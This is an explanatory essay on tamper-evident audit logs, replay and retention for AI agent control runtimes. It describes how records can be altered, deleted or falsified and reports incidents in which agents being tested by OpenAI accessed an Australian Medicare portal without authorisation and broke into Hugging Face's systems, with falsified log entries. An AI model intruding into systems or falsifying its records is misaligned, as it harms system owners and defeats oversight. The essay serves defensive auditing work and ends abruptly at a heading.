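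Suppose a model reads the operations manager's request to "clear out inactive accounts" and classifies it as permission to delete, which the runtime then uses as a fact. After an upgrade, the new model classifies the same request as permission to archive. If the team rebuilds the case from the log using the new model, the state will contain no permission to delete, and the original verdict may look like a mistake even though nobody has altered the logged events.

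Batch-invariant inference can't prevent this, because the model or its prompt has changed. It is safer to log the classification with the model and prompt versions, and to use the stored classification in every replay. If the team wants the new model's classification, it can add that as a separate event. The log would then show which classification the runtime had when it acted.

### When the check is itself a model

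The same problem can affect the verdict directly. Suppose a classifier scores outgoing text for leaked personal data, and the runtime blocks anything that scores 0.80 or more. An email scores 0.81 and the runtime blocks it. An investigator later runs the classifier again and gets 0.79, which would have let the email through.

If the record contains only the verdict, the investigator can't tell whether the runtime made an error, someone altered the record, or the score varied. If the record also contains the original score of 0.81, the replay applies the threshold to it and returns a block. The record should keep the score at full precision, because a score of 0.7996 rounded to 0.80 would turn an "allow" into a "block" during replay.

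Running the classifier again can still show whether the verdict depended on chance. If 20 runs on the same email give scores between 0.78 and 0.82, it largely did, and the team might decide to send such cases to a person. The new scores should go in a separate entry and never replace the original.

Some software leaves model-based verdicts out of its replays. KpiFinity, a project that keeps a ledger of verdicts, treats a mismatch as a sign of either tampering or an evaluator that gives inconsistent results. In the sample report in its documentation, the software replayed 462 of 500 entries and skipped 38. According to a note on one skipped entry, a language model had produced the verdict. The report still labels the result "clean", so a reader needs to check how many entries the label covers. If the ledger held the original scores, the software could at least have checked the thresholds for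 such entries.

### Old decisions under new rules

Counterfactual replay keeps the stored inputs but changes the rules:

$$v' = D(L_{\le k},\, a,\, R,\, V')$$

where $V'$ contains the new versions. The operating team used this method when it tested rule set 15 on past deletion proposals.

The idea of replaying a decision comes from authorization engines, which decide whether a user or program may do something. Open Policy Agent is a widely used open-source example. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) cites two commercial precedents. Styra replays past Open Policy Agent decisions against changed rules or data, and Permit.io replays past access checks against a chosen version of the decision software. The paper notes that neither product was built for agents, where the effective policy may also include the model version, the prompt and the list of tools. Only some of those can be swapped in a replay.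 Changing a threshold requires only a recalculation, but changing the prompt requires running the model again.

A new rule may also need a fact that the old runtime never looked up. If the rule depends on whether a backup of the table exists, and the old records contain nothing about backups, the replay can't return a verdict. The team should count such cases as undetermined, because counting them as unchanged would make the new rule look safer to introduce than it is.

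Even with complete inputs, counterfactual replay can't show what the agent would have done next. For example, the agent deleted the 3,000 supplier rows at 11:40, shortly before rule set 15 took effect. Replaying that decision under the new rules returns "replace", but every later entry in the log comes from an agent whose deletion had succeeded. If the runtime had reported that the rows were in quarantine, the agent might have asked for approval, tried something else or stopped. Replaying its later proposals would therefore produce verdicts on actions it might never have proposed. A team testing a new rule should rely on the results only up to the first changed verdict in each run.

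The team could explore what might have followed by branching the run at that point, giving the model the new message and letting it continue. The branch needs a copy of the database from before the deletion, since the supplier rows are gone from the real one, and it needs to be cut off from live systems. Nakajima points out that in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, branching from a saved point repeats all the later steps, including calls to outside services.

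The evidence for branching is still limited. Nakajima checked 121 branches in the ActiveGraph logs and found that each had copied its earlier history correctly, but none of those histories contained a model call or another outside action. A separate test included a model call, but used an offline stand-in for the model. Even a reliable branch shows only one possible continuation. If the agent asked for approval in 15 of 20 branches, the team could roughly estimate how often it asks in that situation, but still wouldn't know what the agent would have done at 11:40.

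## Protecting records from alteration and omission

A replay won't reveal tampering if someone changes both the stored inputs and the verdict so that they agree. For example, an engineer could change the number of rows in decision 2071 from 4,000 to 400 and the verdict from "replace" to "allow". Under rule set 14, a deletion of 400 rows scores only 0.2, so the replay would also return "allow".

A record can fail in four ways. Someone may alter it later, someone may delete it, the runtime may never write it, or it may be false from the start.

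| Failure | Example | What prevents or reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed later | An engineer changes the number of rows that reached quarantine | A hash chain or Merkle tree whose latest hash an outsider also holds; signatures; write-once storage |
| Deleted later | Someone removes the record of the 3,000-row supplier deletion | The same methods, plus sequence numbers |
| Never written | A change reaches the database without passing through the runtime | Heartbeats, and comparison with the harness's and the database's records |
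| False when written | The runtime records 4,000 rows in quarantine when only 3,900 arrived | Independent capture |

Cryptography helps mainly with changes and deletions. To find an unwritten or false record, an investigator needs evidence from another system.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $r_i$ is the record and $h_{i-1}$ is the previous hash. A change to any record therefore changes its own hash and every later one.

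Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 32-byte hashes, but a much simpler function is enough to show how the chain works. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number in the record, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. Suppose only 3,900 of the 4,000 rows reached quarantine, and someone later edits the third record to hide the loss.

| Record | Number stored | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
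|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rows the query found | 4,000 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Rows the runtime ordered into quarantine | 4,000 | 384 | 384 |
| 3. Rows that arrived | 3,900, edited to 4,000 | 849 | 949 |
| 4. Rule set in force the next day | 15 | 412 | 521 |

If the editor changes only the number, an auditor who recomputes the third hash gets 949, which doesn't match the stored 849. If the editor also replaces 849 with 949, the mismatch moves to the fourth record. If the editor then replaces 412 with 521, every hash in the log matches its record again.

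An operator who controls the whole log can therefore rebuild the chain, which takes a computer seconds for a million records. Only someone who kept the original 412 can see the change. The simple function is also weak because adding 997 to a number leaves the hash unchanged. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash.

Deleting a record from the middle of a hash chain breaks the chain, just as editing a record does. But deleting the last record leaves a shorter chain that passes every check, so an auditor needs a copy of the latest hash, kept outside the log, to detect the deletion.

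### Signatures, witnesses and published checkpoints

Only the holder of a private key can compute a digital signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the runtime signs each hash, an intruder who can edit the log but doesn't have the private key can't produce a valid signature for a new hash.

How well signing protects a log depends on who holds the signing key. In *AGTP-LOG* (2026), a draft posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force, the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so an agent can't forge its own audit trail. An operator that runs the platform can still rewrite the log and sign it again. In another draft, *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, Emirdag (2026) objects that operators can change the logs they control and that no third party vouches for those logs. The draft proposes putting evidence of what agents did into independent custody.

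An intruder who takes over the machine may also obtain its signing key. Designers can limit the damage by having the runtime regularly compute a new key from the old one and then destroy the old one. The calculation can't be reversed, so the intruder can't recover earlier keys and can forge only entries from after the break-in. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) traces this goal, known as forward integrity, to a 1997 report by Bellare and Yee. The method assumes that the logging system works as intended until the break-in, but an operator who planned to cheat could keep the old keys.

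For this reason, Crosby and Wallach treat the logging system as untrusted from the beginning. After each new event, the system signs and publishes a commitment, a hash that fixes the whole log up to that point. An outside witness can keep these commitments as checkpoints. Surety, a commercial service influenced by Haber and Stornetta's earlier hash-chain time-stamping service, publishes its latest hash in a newspaper once a week. If the database operator had published the hash 412 this way, the rebuilt chain ending in 521 would not match it.

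A checkpoint protects only the records that came before it. An operator that publishes one every hour can rewrite up to an hour of records before anyone has a hash to compare them with. More frequent checkpoints shorten this period.

An operator could also keep two versions of the log, each of which passes its own checks, and show one to a customer and the other to a regulator. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) describes this problem in public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The specification therefore treats each log as a trusted third party. Users can detect conflicting versions by comparing the signed checkpoints they have received, a technique known as gossip, but the specification doesn't define how they should do so.

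Crosby and Wallach's design requires anyone who submits an event to pass the resulting commitment to auditors immediately. At least one auditor must be honest, and together the auditors must check every commitment. For an agent's log, the customer, an outside auditor and the receiving service could each keep copies, so the operator couldn't change the history unless all three cooperated.

### Merkle trees

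Crosby and Wallach estimate that proving one event is present in a log of 80 million might take 800 MB of data with a hash chain. Their prototype needs only 3 KB because it stores the hashes in a tree.

In a Merkle tree, software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, the root. For four records with hashes $L_1$ to $L_4$, the root is

$$H(H(L_1, L_2), H(L_3, L_4))$$

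and the operator publishes the root as the checkpoint. To show that record 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the record along with $L_4$ and $H(L_1, L_2)$. The auditor hashes the record, combines the result with $L_4$, combines that with $H(L_1, L_2)$, and compares the answer with the published root. These two supplied hashes are the inclusion proof, and the auditor never sees the other three records.

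Each doubling of the log adds at most one hash to the proof, so a log of $n$ records needs at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ hashes. For a million records, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. Laurie and colleagues add one marker byte when hashing a record and a different one when hashing a pair of hashes. Without these markers, someone could pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

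A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the auditor has the root for the four records, and the log has since grown to eight. The operator supplies a single hash that covers records 5 to 8. The auditor combines it with the old root and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had altered record 3 in the meantime, it could not find a hash that made the two match. For a log of $n$ records, the proof needs at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ hashes, or 21 for a million records.

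These proofs can reveal tampering only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that anyone who controls the logging system and knows nobody will check a particular event can tamper with it undetected. Auditors should therefore choose which records to check without telling the operator in advance.

### Finding records that are missing

Sequence numbers are the simplest way to find a missing record. If the log goes from decision 2070 to decision 2072, an investigator knows to look for decision 2071. The runtime should assign the number before it evaluates the action, so that a crash during the evaluation leaves a gap. Investigators cannot use sequence numbers to find actions that never reached the runtime, because those actions were never numbered.

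If a log contains no decisions between 14:05 and 14:20, the agent may have been idle or the log may have stopped working. To distinguish the two, the runtime can write a heartbeat, a short entry at fixed intervals with the time and the number of the latest decision. Fifteen minutes without heartbeats would mean that the log was down. The heartbeats need to take the same route to storage as the decision records, because heartbeats from a separate program could continue after decision logging had failed. An outside monitor should check that they arrive, since a runtime that has crashed can't report its own failure.

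An investigator can find changes that lack a decision record by comparing the runtime's records with those of the receiving service. This won't uncover missing records of blocked calls, because those calls never reach the service. To find them, the investigator can compare the runtime's verdicts with the harness's record of proposed calls. If the harness recorded 90 proposed calls, and the runtime has 80 verdicts allowing a call and eight blocking one, two verdicts are missing.

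If the logs are too large to compare in full, an auditor can take $n$ random changes from the service's records and ask the operator for the matching decision records. If a fraction $f$ of the changes have no decision record, the probability of finding at least one is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If 1% of records are missing, a sample of 300 would find at least one missing record about 95% of the time. If only one record in 10,000 is missing, the same sample would find one about 3% of the time. Sampling can therefore uncover a systematic failure, but it would probably miss a single hidden record.

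In Certificate Transparency, a log returns a signed timestamp when it accepts a certificate, and Laurie and colleagues intend that browsers will eventually refuse certificates without one. Similarly, a database could refuse an agent's commands unless they arrive with a signed acknowledgement from the agent's log. An unlogged action would then fail instead of leaving a gap for someone to find later.

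The acknowledgement is a promise that the record will appear. A certificate log may take up to a set maximum time to add an entry, and may show users a checkpoint up to that old, so a bad certificate can be in use for up to twice that time before anyone can find it. The database should therefore keep the acknowledgement and later request an inclusion proof. If the log can't provide one, the signed acknowledgement is evidence against the log.

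### Write-once storage and separate credentials

Hashes can reveal that records have been lost but can't recover them. Write-once storage is designed to prevent such losses by accepting new records and blocking changes to or deletion of existing ones, usually for a set period.

Crosby and Wallach object that the security of write-once appliances depends on the equipment working correctly, which a distant auditor can't verify. Published checkpoints complement write-once storage by letting an outsider check that it has preserved the records. A second copy in another location protects against the physical loss of the first.

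Write-once storage protects records only if its settings are protected too. An administrator who can shorten the retention period or delete the whole storage account can still erase the records. If the records are encrypted, destroying the key has the same effect as deleting them.

The system needs separate credentials for writing records, reading them and managing the store. The runtime's credentials should allow it to add records but not change or remove them, and the agent should have no access to the store. The people who operate the agent shouldn't be able to manage the store, so that they would need someone outside their team to hide a record.

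Write-once storage protects records only after they reach it. If the runtime collects records on a local disk and sends them every ten minutes, someone with access to that disk could alter up to ten minutes of records before they are sent. The store would then preserve the altered version.

### The Agent Audit Trail draft

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format for AI agents that combines several of these methods. It is an individual Internet-Draft, not an adopted standard. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. The IETF's page for the draft showed version 00, dated 29 March 2026, as an individual submission with no assigned publication stream and no intended RFC status. Version 01, available on a mirror site, is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. Its header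 lists "Standards Track", which is only the status the author hopes for.

The IETF's wider work on this subject is also at an early stage. Its *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* is a request for a meeting to discuss a draft charter. Under a related architecture draft posted with the IETF, several components would generate audit records and pass along the context that links those records.

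In Sharif's format, each record is a JSON object, a set of named fields stored as text. Version 01 has 12 mandatory fields. Ten of them give the record's identifier and time, the agent and its version, the session, the type and details of the action, the outcome, how thoroughly the agent's identity was verified, and whether the record came before, during or after the action. The other two hold the previous record's identifier and hash.

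The hash of a JSON record could change if software merely reordered its fields or added a space. Sharif therefore requires a fixed way of writing each record, known as canonicalization, before the software computes its SHA-256 hash:

$$\text{prev\_hash}_N = \text{SHA-256}(\text{canonical}(r_{N-1}))$$

Signatures are optional. A less trusted agent may write its own records, but Sharif recommends an independent recorder for any agent whose identity an outside authority has certified. The recorder should sign with its own key.

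Version 01 requires the record of a denied or escalated decision to come before execution because, Sharif argues, a log written afterwards can't prove that a check stopped the action. But the field that states this order is only a label, and a recorder could write "before" on a record it created later. An optional timestamp from an outside authority shows that the record existed by a certain time, which an investigator can compare with the receiving service's own time for the action.

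A session normally ends with a closing record that contains the number of records and a combined hash of all the records before it. A missing closing record indicates a crash or a truncated log. In the draft, a monitoring system then adds a substitute record that attributes the ending to crash recovery. If someone had deliberately removed the final records, this explanation would be wrong, so an investigator shouldn't treat the substitute as proof of a crash.

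Each session also starts a new chain with no link to the previous session, so someone could delete an entire session without breaking any other chain. Sharif recommends storing each session's combined hash in a separate system that only accepts additions, which would reveal the deletion. Operators should also number the sessions or log their start elsewhere, because a session deleted before it closes has no combined hash.

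The draft recommends one store for everyday searches and another that only accepts additions, ideally controlled by a compliance team or outside auditor. Software would compare the two every hour or every day. This would reveal a record deleted from one store, but not one that neither store received.

The format alone would fit decision 2071 poorly. Its five outcomes are success, failure, timeout, denied and escalated, with no value for a replacement. It has a field for the original action when a person overrides the agent, but not when software does. It also forbids storing raw inputs and outputs, and keeps only a hash of a tool call's arguments. An operator would need to add fields for the replacement and store the full text separately.

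### What signing and chaining cost

Sharif reports that preparing a typical record takes about 0.1 milliseconds, hashing it 0.01 milliseconds and signing it 1 to 2 milliseconds, for a total of roughly 2 milliseconds on ordinary hardware. At that rate, an agent's 10,000 records a day would take about 20 seconds of computing time. A timestamp from an outside authority takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, so Sharif recommends requesting timestamps in batches. The draft describes neither the hardware nor the test method, so these figures are rough estimates.

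Other recent measurements do not isolate the time spent on logging. Nian and colleagues' 8.3 milliseconds covers both logging and checking the action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* reports that its prototype's protection against tampering worked as designed in tests, but the speed it gives is for reaching a decision and excludes signing it.

In older experiments by Crosby and Wallach, a prototype that signed every commitment stored 1,750 events per second on one processor core, and signing took more than 80% of the processing time. They estimated that signing one commitment in 16 would raise the rate to about 17,000 events per second. Signing less often delays the signature on some events, so an operator could do this for routine reads and sign the records of deletions and payments immediately.

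For most agents, signing records adds little delay compared with the time a model takes to respond, so the delay is a weak reason to leave records of irreversible actions unprotected.

### False entries

The main objection to all these methods is that they protect a false entry just as well as a true one. If the runtime records 4,000 rows in quarantine when only 3,900 arrived, the hash, the signature and the inclusion proof will all be valid. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious participant can insert garbage into their log. The records of the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face also contained falsified entries.

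The best safeguard is to have another system record the same event independently. The database can count the rows that arrived and sign its own record. If it counts 3,900 and the runtime recorded a different number, the investigator knows that at least one count is wrong and can examine the quarantine table. The runtime's record alone would not reveal the discrepancy.

The two records must come from different observations. If the database's log copies the number the runtime sent, any error in that number will appear in both records. The records can also share an error if one faulty program supplies both systems or one person controls both. A second signature adds little in these cases because both records come from the same source.

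Some facts are known only to the person who records them. For example, a reviewer may write that they checked the affected rows before approving an action when they didn't. Other records, such as how long the review took, could cast doubt on this claim, but none can show directly what the reviewer considered.

Preserving a false entry still has some value because it shows what its author claimed and when. If the reviewer's entry is signed and an outside witness holds its hash, the reviewer can't later replace the explanation with a better one. An investigator can then compare the original claim with later evidence.

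## Audit exports, retention and privacy

A reviewer outside the operating team rarely gets access to the whole log. The team usually gives the reviewer an audit export, a selected copy of the records that the reviewer can check independently. The export's usefulness depends on which records the team selects, and it can't include any the team has already deleted.

### How a team builds an export

Suppose an outside auditor asks whether the runtime let an agent delete more than 1,000 rows without approval in the month before rule set 15 took effect. The log holds 300,000 decisions for that month, and 201 of them concern proposed deletions. These are the 200 proposals on which the team tested its new rule, plus the deletion of supplier rows at 11:40 on the day of the change. The team could prepare the export as follows:

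1. Write down the question and the exact period, including the time zone.
2. Run a selection query, and save its full text and the position in the log at which it ran.
3. Copy the matching records, the approvals and outcomes they link to, and whatever a reader needs to interpret them. Here that means rule set 14 and the schema, which defines each field.
4. Redact what the auditor doesn't need or may not see, and give a reason for each redaction.
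5. Write a manifest, which lists every file with its number of records and its hash.
6. State the known gaps in the records.
7. Record who requested the export, ran the query, made the redactions and received the files. The sender and the recipient both sign the manifest, so neither can later substitute a different set of files.

For the third step, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) suggests linking to archived copies of a tool's public documentation from the time of the incident, because the tool's instructions may have changed since. The hashes in the manifest show that nobody has changed the files since the export. To connect the files to the original log, the auditor also needs inclusion proofs against an earlier checkpoint.

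Teams often don't know what is missing from their logs. Brandy Wityak, who handles incidents for the security company LevelBlue, describes clients who took three days to report that they couldn't find the logs she had requested, or had never stored them. In Help Net Security's interview *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, she calls this one of the most consistent problems she sees. The team should retrieve a few records of each kind before writing the statement of gaps. A useful entry gives the missing period, the type of record, the cause, and the questions nobody can now answer.

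### Why the selection query belongs in the export

The team might misread the auditor's question as one about interventions and search for deletions that the runtime blocked or replaced. That query would return decision 2071 but miss the ten deletions the auditor wants, because the runtime allowed all ten. In nine of them, the new rule changed the verdict from "allow" to "replace", and the tenth is the supplier deletion. Every hash in the export would match, and an auditor who saw only that export could conclude that no unapproved bulk deletion had gone through.

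If $M$ is the set of records the query returned and $R$ the set that bears on the question, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|M \cap R|}{|M|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|M \cap R|}{|R|}$$

The auditor can work out an export's precision by reading it. Recall also depends on relevant records that the query missed, so the auditor needs the query, the number of records left after each of its conditions, and a sample of the records it excluded. The team should first fix the log's contents with a checkpoint, and the auditor should then choose the sample.

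With a correct query, the auditor could read all 191 deletion proposals that didn't match. The other 299,799 decisions are harder to check. For example, a command that overwrites a table also destroys rows, but the runtime may not have classed it as a deletion. As with missing records, a random sample of 300 can't rule out that 1% of these decisions, nearly 3,000, are missed deletions. The auditor would probably achieve more by questioning how the query defines a deletion than by reading a larger sample.

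OpenAI uses similar sampling to monitor its own agents. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, a random 5% of the activity that passes the company's first screening gets further review, in case the screening missed something.

A query can also fail because it relies on someone's earlier interpretation of an event. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that some of OpenAI's alerts were misread after an incident in September 2026. When an agent didn't get the information it was looking for, this was taken as a sign that it had failed to reach an outside service, although its requests had left the isolated environment. A search for the requests themselves would have found those cases, which a search for successful attempts would have missed.

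### Redacting a record without breaking its hash

If the team blacks out a name in a record, the record's hash no longer matches, and the auditor can't distinguish the redaction from tampering. Designers can avoid this by having the runtime hash each field separately when it writes the record:

$$c_i = H(s_i, n_i, v_i)$$

Here $n_i$ is the field's name, $v_i$ its value, and $s_i$ a random number called a salt. The runtime then computes the record's hash from all the $c_i$. In this method, called selective disclosure, the team gives the auditor the value and salt of each field it discloses, and only $c_i$ for each field it withholds. The auditor can recompute the record's hash in both cases.

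Without a salt, anyone could discover a date of birth by hashing every possible date and checking which one matches, because a century contains only about 36,500 dates.

For decision 2071, the team could disclose the rules, scores, verdict and row counts, and withhold the customers' details. For this to work well, the agent's context should be split into separately hashed segments. If it were a single field, hiding one customer's address would also hide the manager's request. The runtime has to compute the separate hashes when it writes the record. For an older record with a single hash, the team could ask an independent person to compare the original with the redacted copy and sign a statement that the two match apart from the redactions.

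An auditor can confirm that a withheld value hasn't changed, but can't replay the verdict of a rule that reads it or search hidden text for an instruction that came from a retrieved document. Because each field has its own salt, the same name produces a different hash in every record, so the auditor can't tell whether the manager who requested a deletion also approved it. The team could replace each name with a label such as "Person 7" throughout the export. The auditor could then link one person's actions across records, but someone with access to the originals would have to check the labels, and a long pattern of actions might reveal who Person 7 is.

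Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports contain redacted logs and that developers keep more complete ones for investigators who request them. An auditor who suspects that a redaction hides something important could then request the more complete log.

### Keeping everything or keeping little

Redaction limits what an auditor sees, but the operator still holds the originals. Keeping every context in full conflicts with data-protection rules, which generally require organizations to collect only the personal data they need and delete it when they no longer need it.

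The argument for keeping full contexts is that nobody can predict which part will matter. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete inputs and outputs by default, for both the model and the software around it. Complete records also support tests that nobody had planned when the records were made, including replays for which summaries would not be enough. For example, Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI replayed recorded activity from its July 2026 incident to find out whether its new monitoring would have caught the incident.

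However, the database agent's context could contain details of 4,000 customers who have never dealt with the agent and may not know it exists. Contexts can also contain passwords and confidential plans. Keeping all of this in one place makes it an attractive target for thieves, and the operator might later be tempted to use it for other purposes, such as monitoring staff. Almost none of the stored contexts will ever help an investigation, so most of the people in them bear the risk without any benefit.

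Both arguments are sound, and which should prevail depends largely on how long the operator keeps the data and who can open it.

### What storage costs

Cost is a weaker reason for deleting contexts. If a runtime makes 10,000 decisions a day and stores 400 KB of context for each, it produces

$$10{,}000 \times 400\ \text{KB} = 4\ \text{GB}$$

a day, or about 730 GB over six months. At an illustrative price of $0.03 per GB a month, storing all 730 GB would cost about $22 a month.

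Much of that data is repetition, because each context in a run usually contains most of the previous one. Suppose the 10,000 decisions come from 500 runs of 20 decisions each. Every run starts with 210 KB of context, including 200 KB of standing instructions and tool descriptions shared by all runs. Each later decision adds 20 KB, so the context grows from 210 KB to 590 KB and averages 400 KB.

| Storage method | Per day | Over six months |
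|---|---|---|
| A full copy for every decision | 4 GB | 730 GB |
| Each run's text once | 295 MB | 54 GB |
| Each run's text once, and the shared instructions once a day for all runs | 195 MB | 36 GB |

Each decision record then needs only an ordered list of hashes that identify the pieces of its context, which adds less than 7 MB a day. An investigator can still rebuild the exact text. But losing one shared piece damages every record that uses it, so the store needs a backup. Before deleting a piece, the clean-up software must also check that no remaining record uses it.

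Many companies do not keep most of their logs. Dynatrace (2026), which sells log management software, commissioned a survey of 450 senior leaders at companies with annual revenues of at least $750 million. The research firm Coleman Parkes conducted the survey in January and February 2026. About half of the organizations dropped or never collected some of their logs, and those that did excluded 86% of their log data on average. Respondents estimated that their organizations spent nearly $2.5 million a year on logging, including collection, indexing, search and storage.

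Dynatrace has a commercial interest in presenting older logging methods as inadequate. The survey also covers logs of every kind, so it doesn't show how many records of agents' decisions companies lose. The survey is better evidence that companies routinely delete logs to save money. Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach* points out that the people who make these cuts are often on a different team from those who investigate incidents. A control runtime's decision records should therefore have their own retention rule, which a cost-cutting team can't change alone.

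### The Medicare portal and the time to discovery

Records are useful to an investigator only if they still exist when someone discovers the problem. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

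| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the access | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |

OpenAI found the access in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the discovery depended on stored records of what its agents had done. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier live monitoring did not cover every training and inference workload that used tools. For runs that weren't monitored live, stored records were the company's main chance of finding a problem later. The portal's operators didn't detect the access either.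 According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed it.

OpenAI's email to the agency suggests that the records were detailed. OpenAI wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. To know this, OpenAI probably needed the agent's commands and at least some of the portal's responses. OpenAI also reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records or deleted data. That finding requires more complete records than the others. One stored command can prove that the agent read a file, but OpenAI could miss a deletion if a single command was not recorded.

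If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, the evidence would have been gone before the review could find it. Investigators could also check OpenAI's account against the portal's logs. If the agency had kept those logs for only 90 days, it would have deleted the entries for 19 June on 17 September, two days after confirming the vulnerability. Whoever discovers an incident should therefore notify the other parties quickly, even before finishing the analysis, so that they can suspend their deletions.

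Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, describes another June access that took even longer to find. It involved a New South Wales government website that held non-public data on bushfires. OpenAI discovered it on 29 September, at least 91 days later, so a 90-day limit would have destroyed the evidence.

An operator can't safely choose a retention period based on how old past incidents were when it discovered them. If it deletes everything after 90 days, it can never find an older incident in its records, so 90 days will always seem long enough. A set of linked records is also complete only until the first of them is deleted. If the decision record is kept for two years but the database's log for only 30 days, nobody can independently confirm the outcome after the first month.

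OpenAI is still searching 50 petabytes (50 million GB) of material at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. At the illustrative price above, storing that much data would cost $1.5 million a month, about a tenth of the monthly cost of searching it. Operators could make such searches cheaper by putting the outside addresses an agent contacted and the credentials it used in separate fields when they write the record.

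OpenAI is looking for cases where models accessed and changed websites, or took actions involving passwords or other credentials. That description helps outsiders understand the search, but they would need the actual queries to judge what the review might miss.

### Tiered access and retention

A workable compromise is to keep a small record of every decision for a long time, and to keep full contexts longer than usual only where they are most likely to matter. The periods below are examples, and the law may require different ones.

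| What the operator keeps | Who can open it | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Decision records without the text of the context | Operating team and auditors | Two years |
| Full context of interventions, and of permitted actions that are hard to reverse | Named investigators, with a second person's approval | Two years |
| Full context of a random 1% of other decisions | Named investigators, with a second person's approval | Two years |
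| Full context of all remaining decisions | Named investigators, with a second person's approval | Six months |

Keeping interventions for longer takes little storage. At the earlier rate of 40 replacements per 1,000 decisions, two years of full contexts would take up about 117 GB, even without removing repeated text. The random sample lets investigators compare interventions with ordinary decisions and test their queries, although it means keeping some people's data for no reason specific to them.

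This arrangement is weak because the runtime's own verdict largely determines what is kept. If a runtime mistook an intrusion like the one in the Medicare case for ordinary reading, the context would probably fall into the last row. Six months would have been enough for both Australian discoveries, but OpenAI expects to find more cases from months ago. Operators should therefore apply the longer retention period to actions on systems they don't own. Ezell and colleagues similarly recommend longer retention for agents that work in riskier settings or use riskier tools, even without a reported incident. They would also let developers extend the default period when an investigation requires it.

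An operator using an outside provider's model shouldn't count on the provider to have a second copy. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) sets out terms under which OpenAI does not keep eligible customers' prompts and responses after processing a request, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material.

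In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a system that looks for risks across several interactions while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI is also developing an option to store the content on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated software examines the content and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. This protects confidentiality well, but it leaves the customer responsible for keeping the evidence. If the customer has deleted the content by the time someone asks about an alert, OpenAI has no copy and cannot reconstruct what the agent saw.

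Encryption can also help an operator delete personal data without breaking the log. If each context has its own key, the operator can destroy the key when the retention period ends and leave the encrypted text and its hash in place. Any stored text that contexts share needs separate keys, which must last as long as any record that uses the text. The operator should log each scheduled deletion and the rule that required it, so that the next export can list the deletion as a known gap and an auditor can distinguish it from an unexplained loss.

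## Rebuilding an incident: the OpenAI and Hugging Face case of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers each reconstructed the attack from different records. The three accounts agree on the main events. Most of the remaining questions are unanswered because a record was missing or false, or because the investigators couldn't see it.

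### Matching causes to evidence

Ezell and colleagues propose a method for deciding which records an investigation of an AI agent needs. They draw on fields such as aviation, where investigators examine the conditions, supervision and management decisions behind a pilot's error. For AI agents, they sort possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, learning method, standing instructions, and scaffolding (or harness). Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as an unclear task, a tool with more access than the task requires, or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

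Investigators can test each possible cause against activity logs, system documentation, or information about the tools. Suppose an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and then sends a user's private data to a stranger. The activity log would contain the page's text and perhaps the agent's reasoning. Investigators would need the documentation to learn whether the scaffolding should have removed the instructions, and information about the tools to learn what data the agent could reach.

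### The attack and its likely causes

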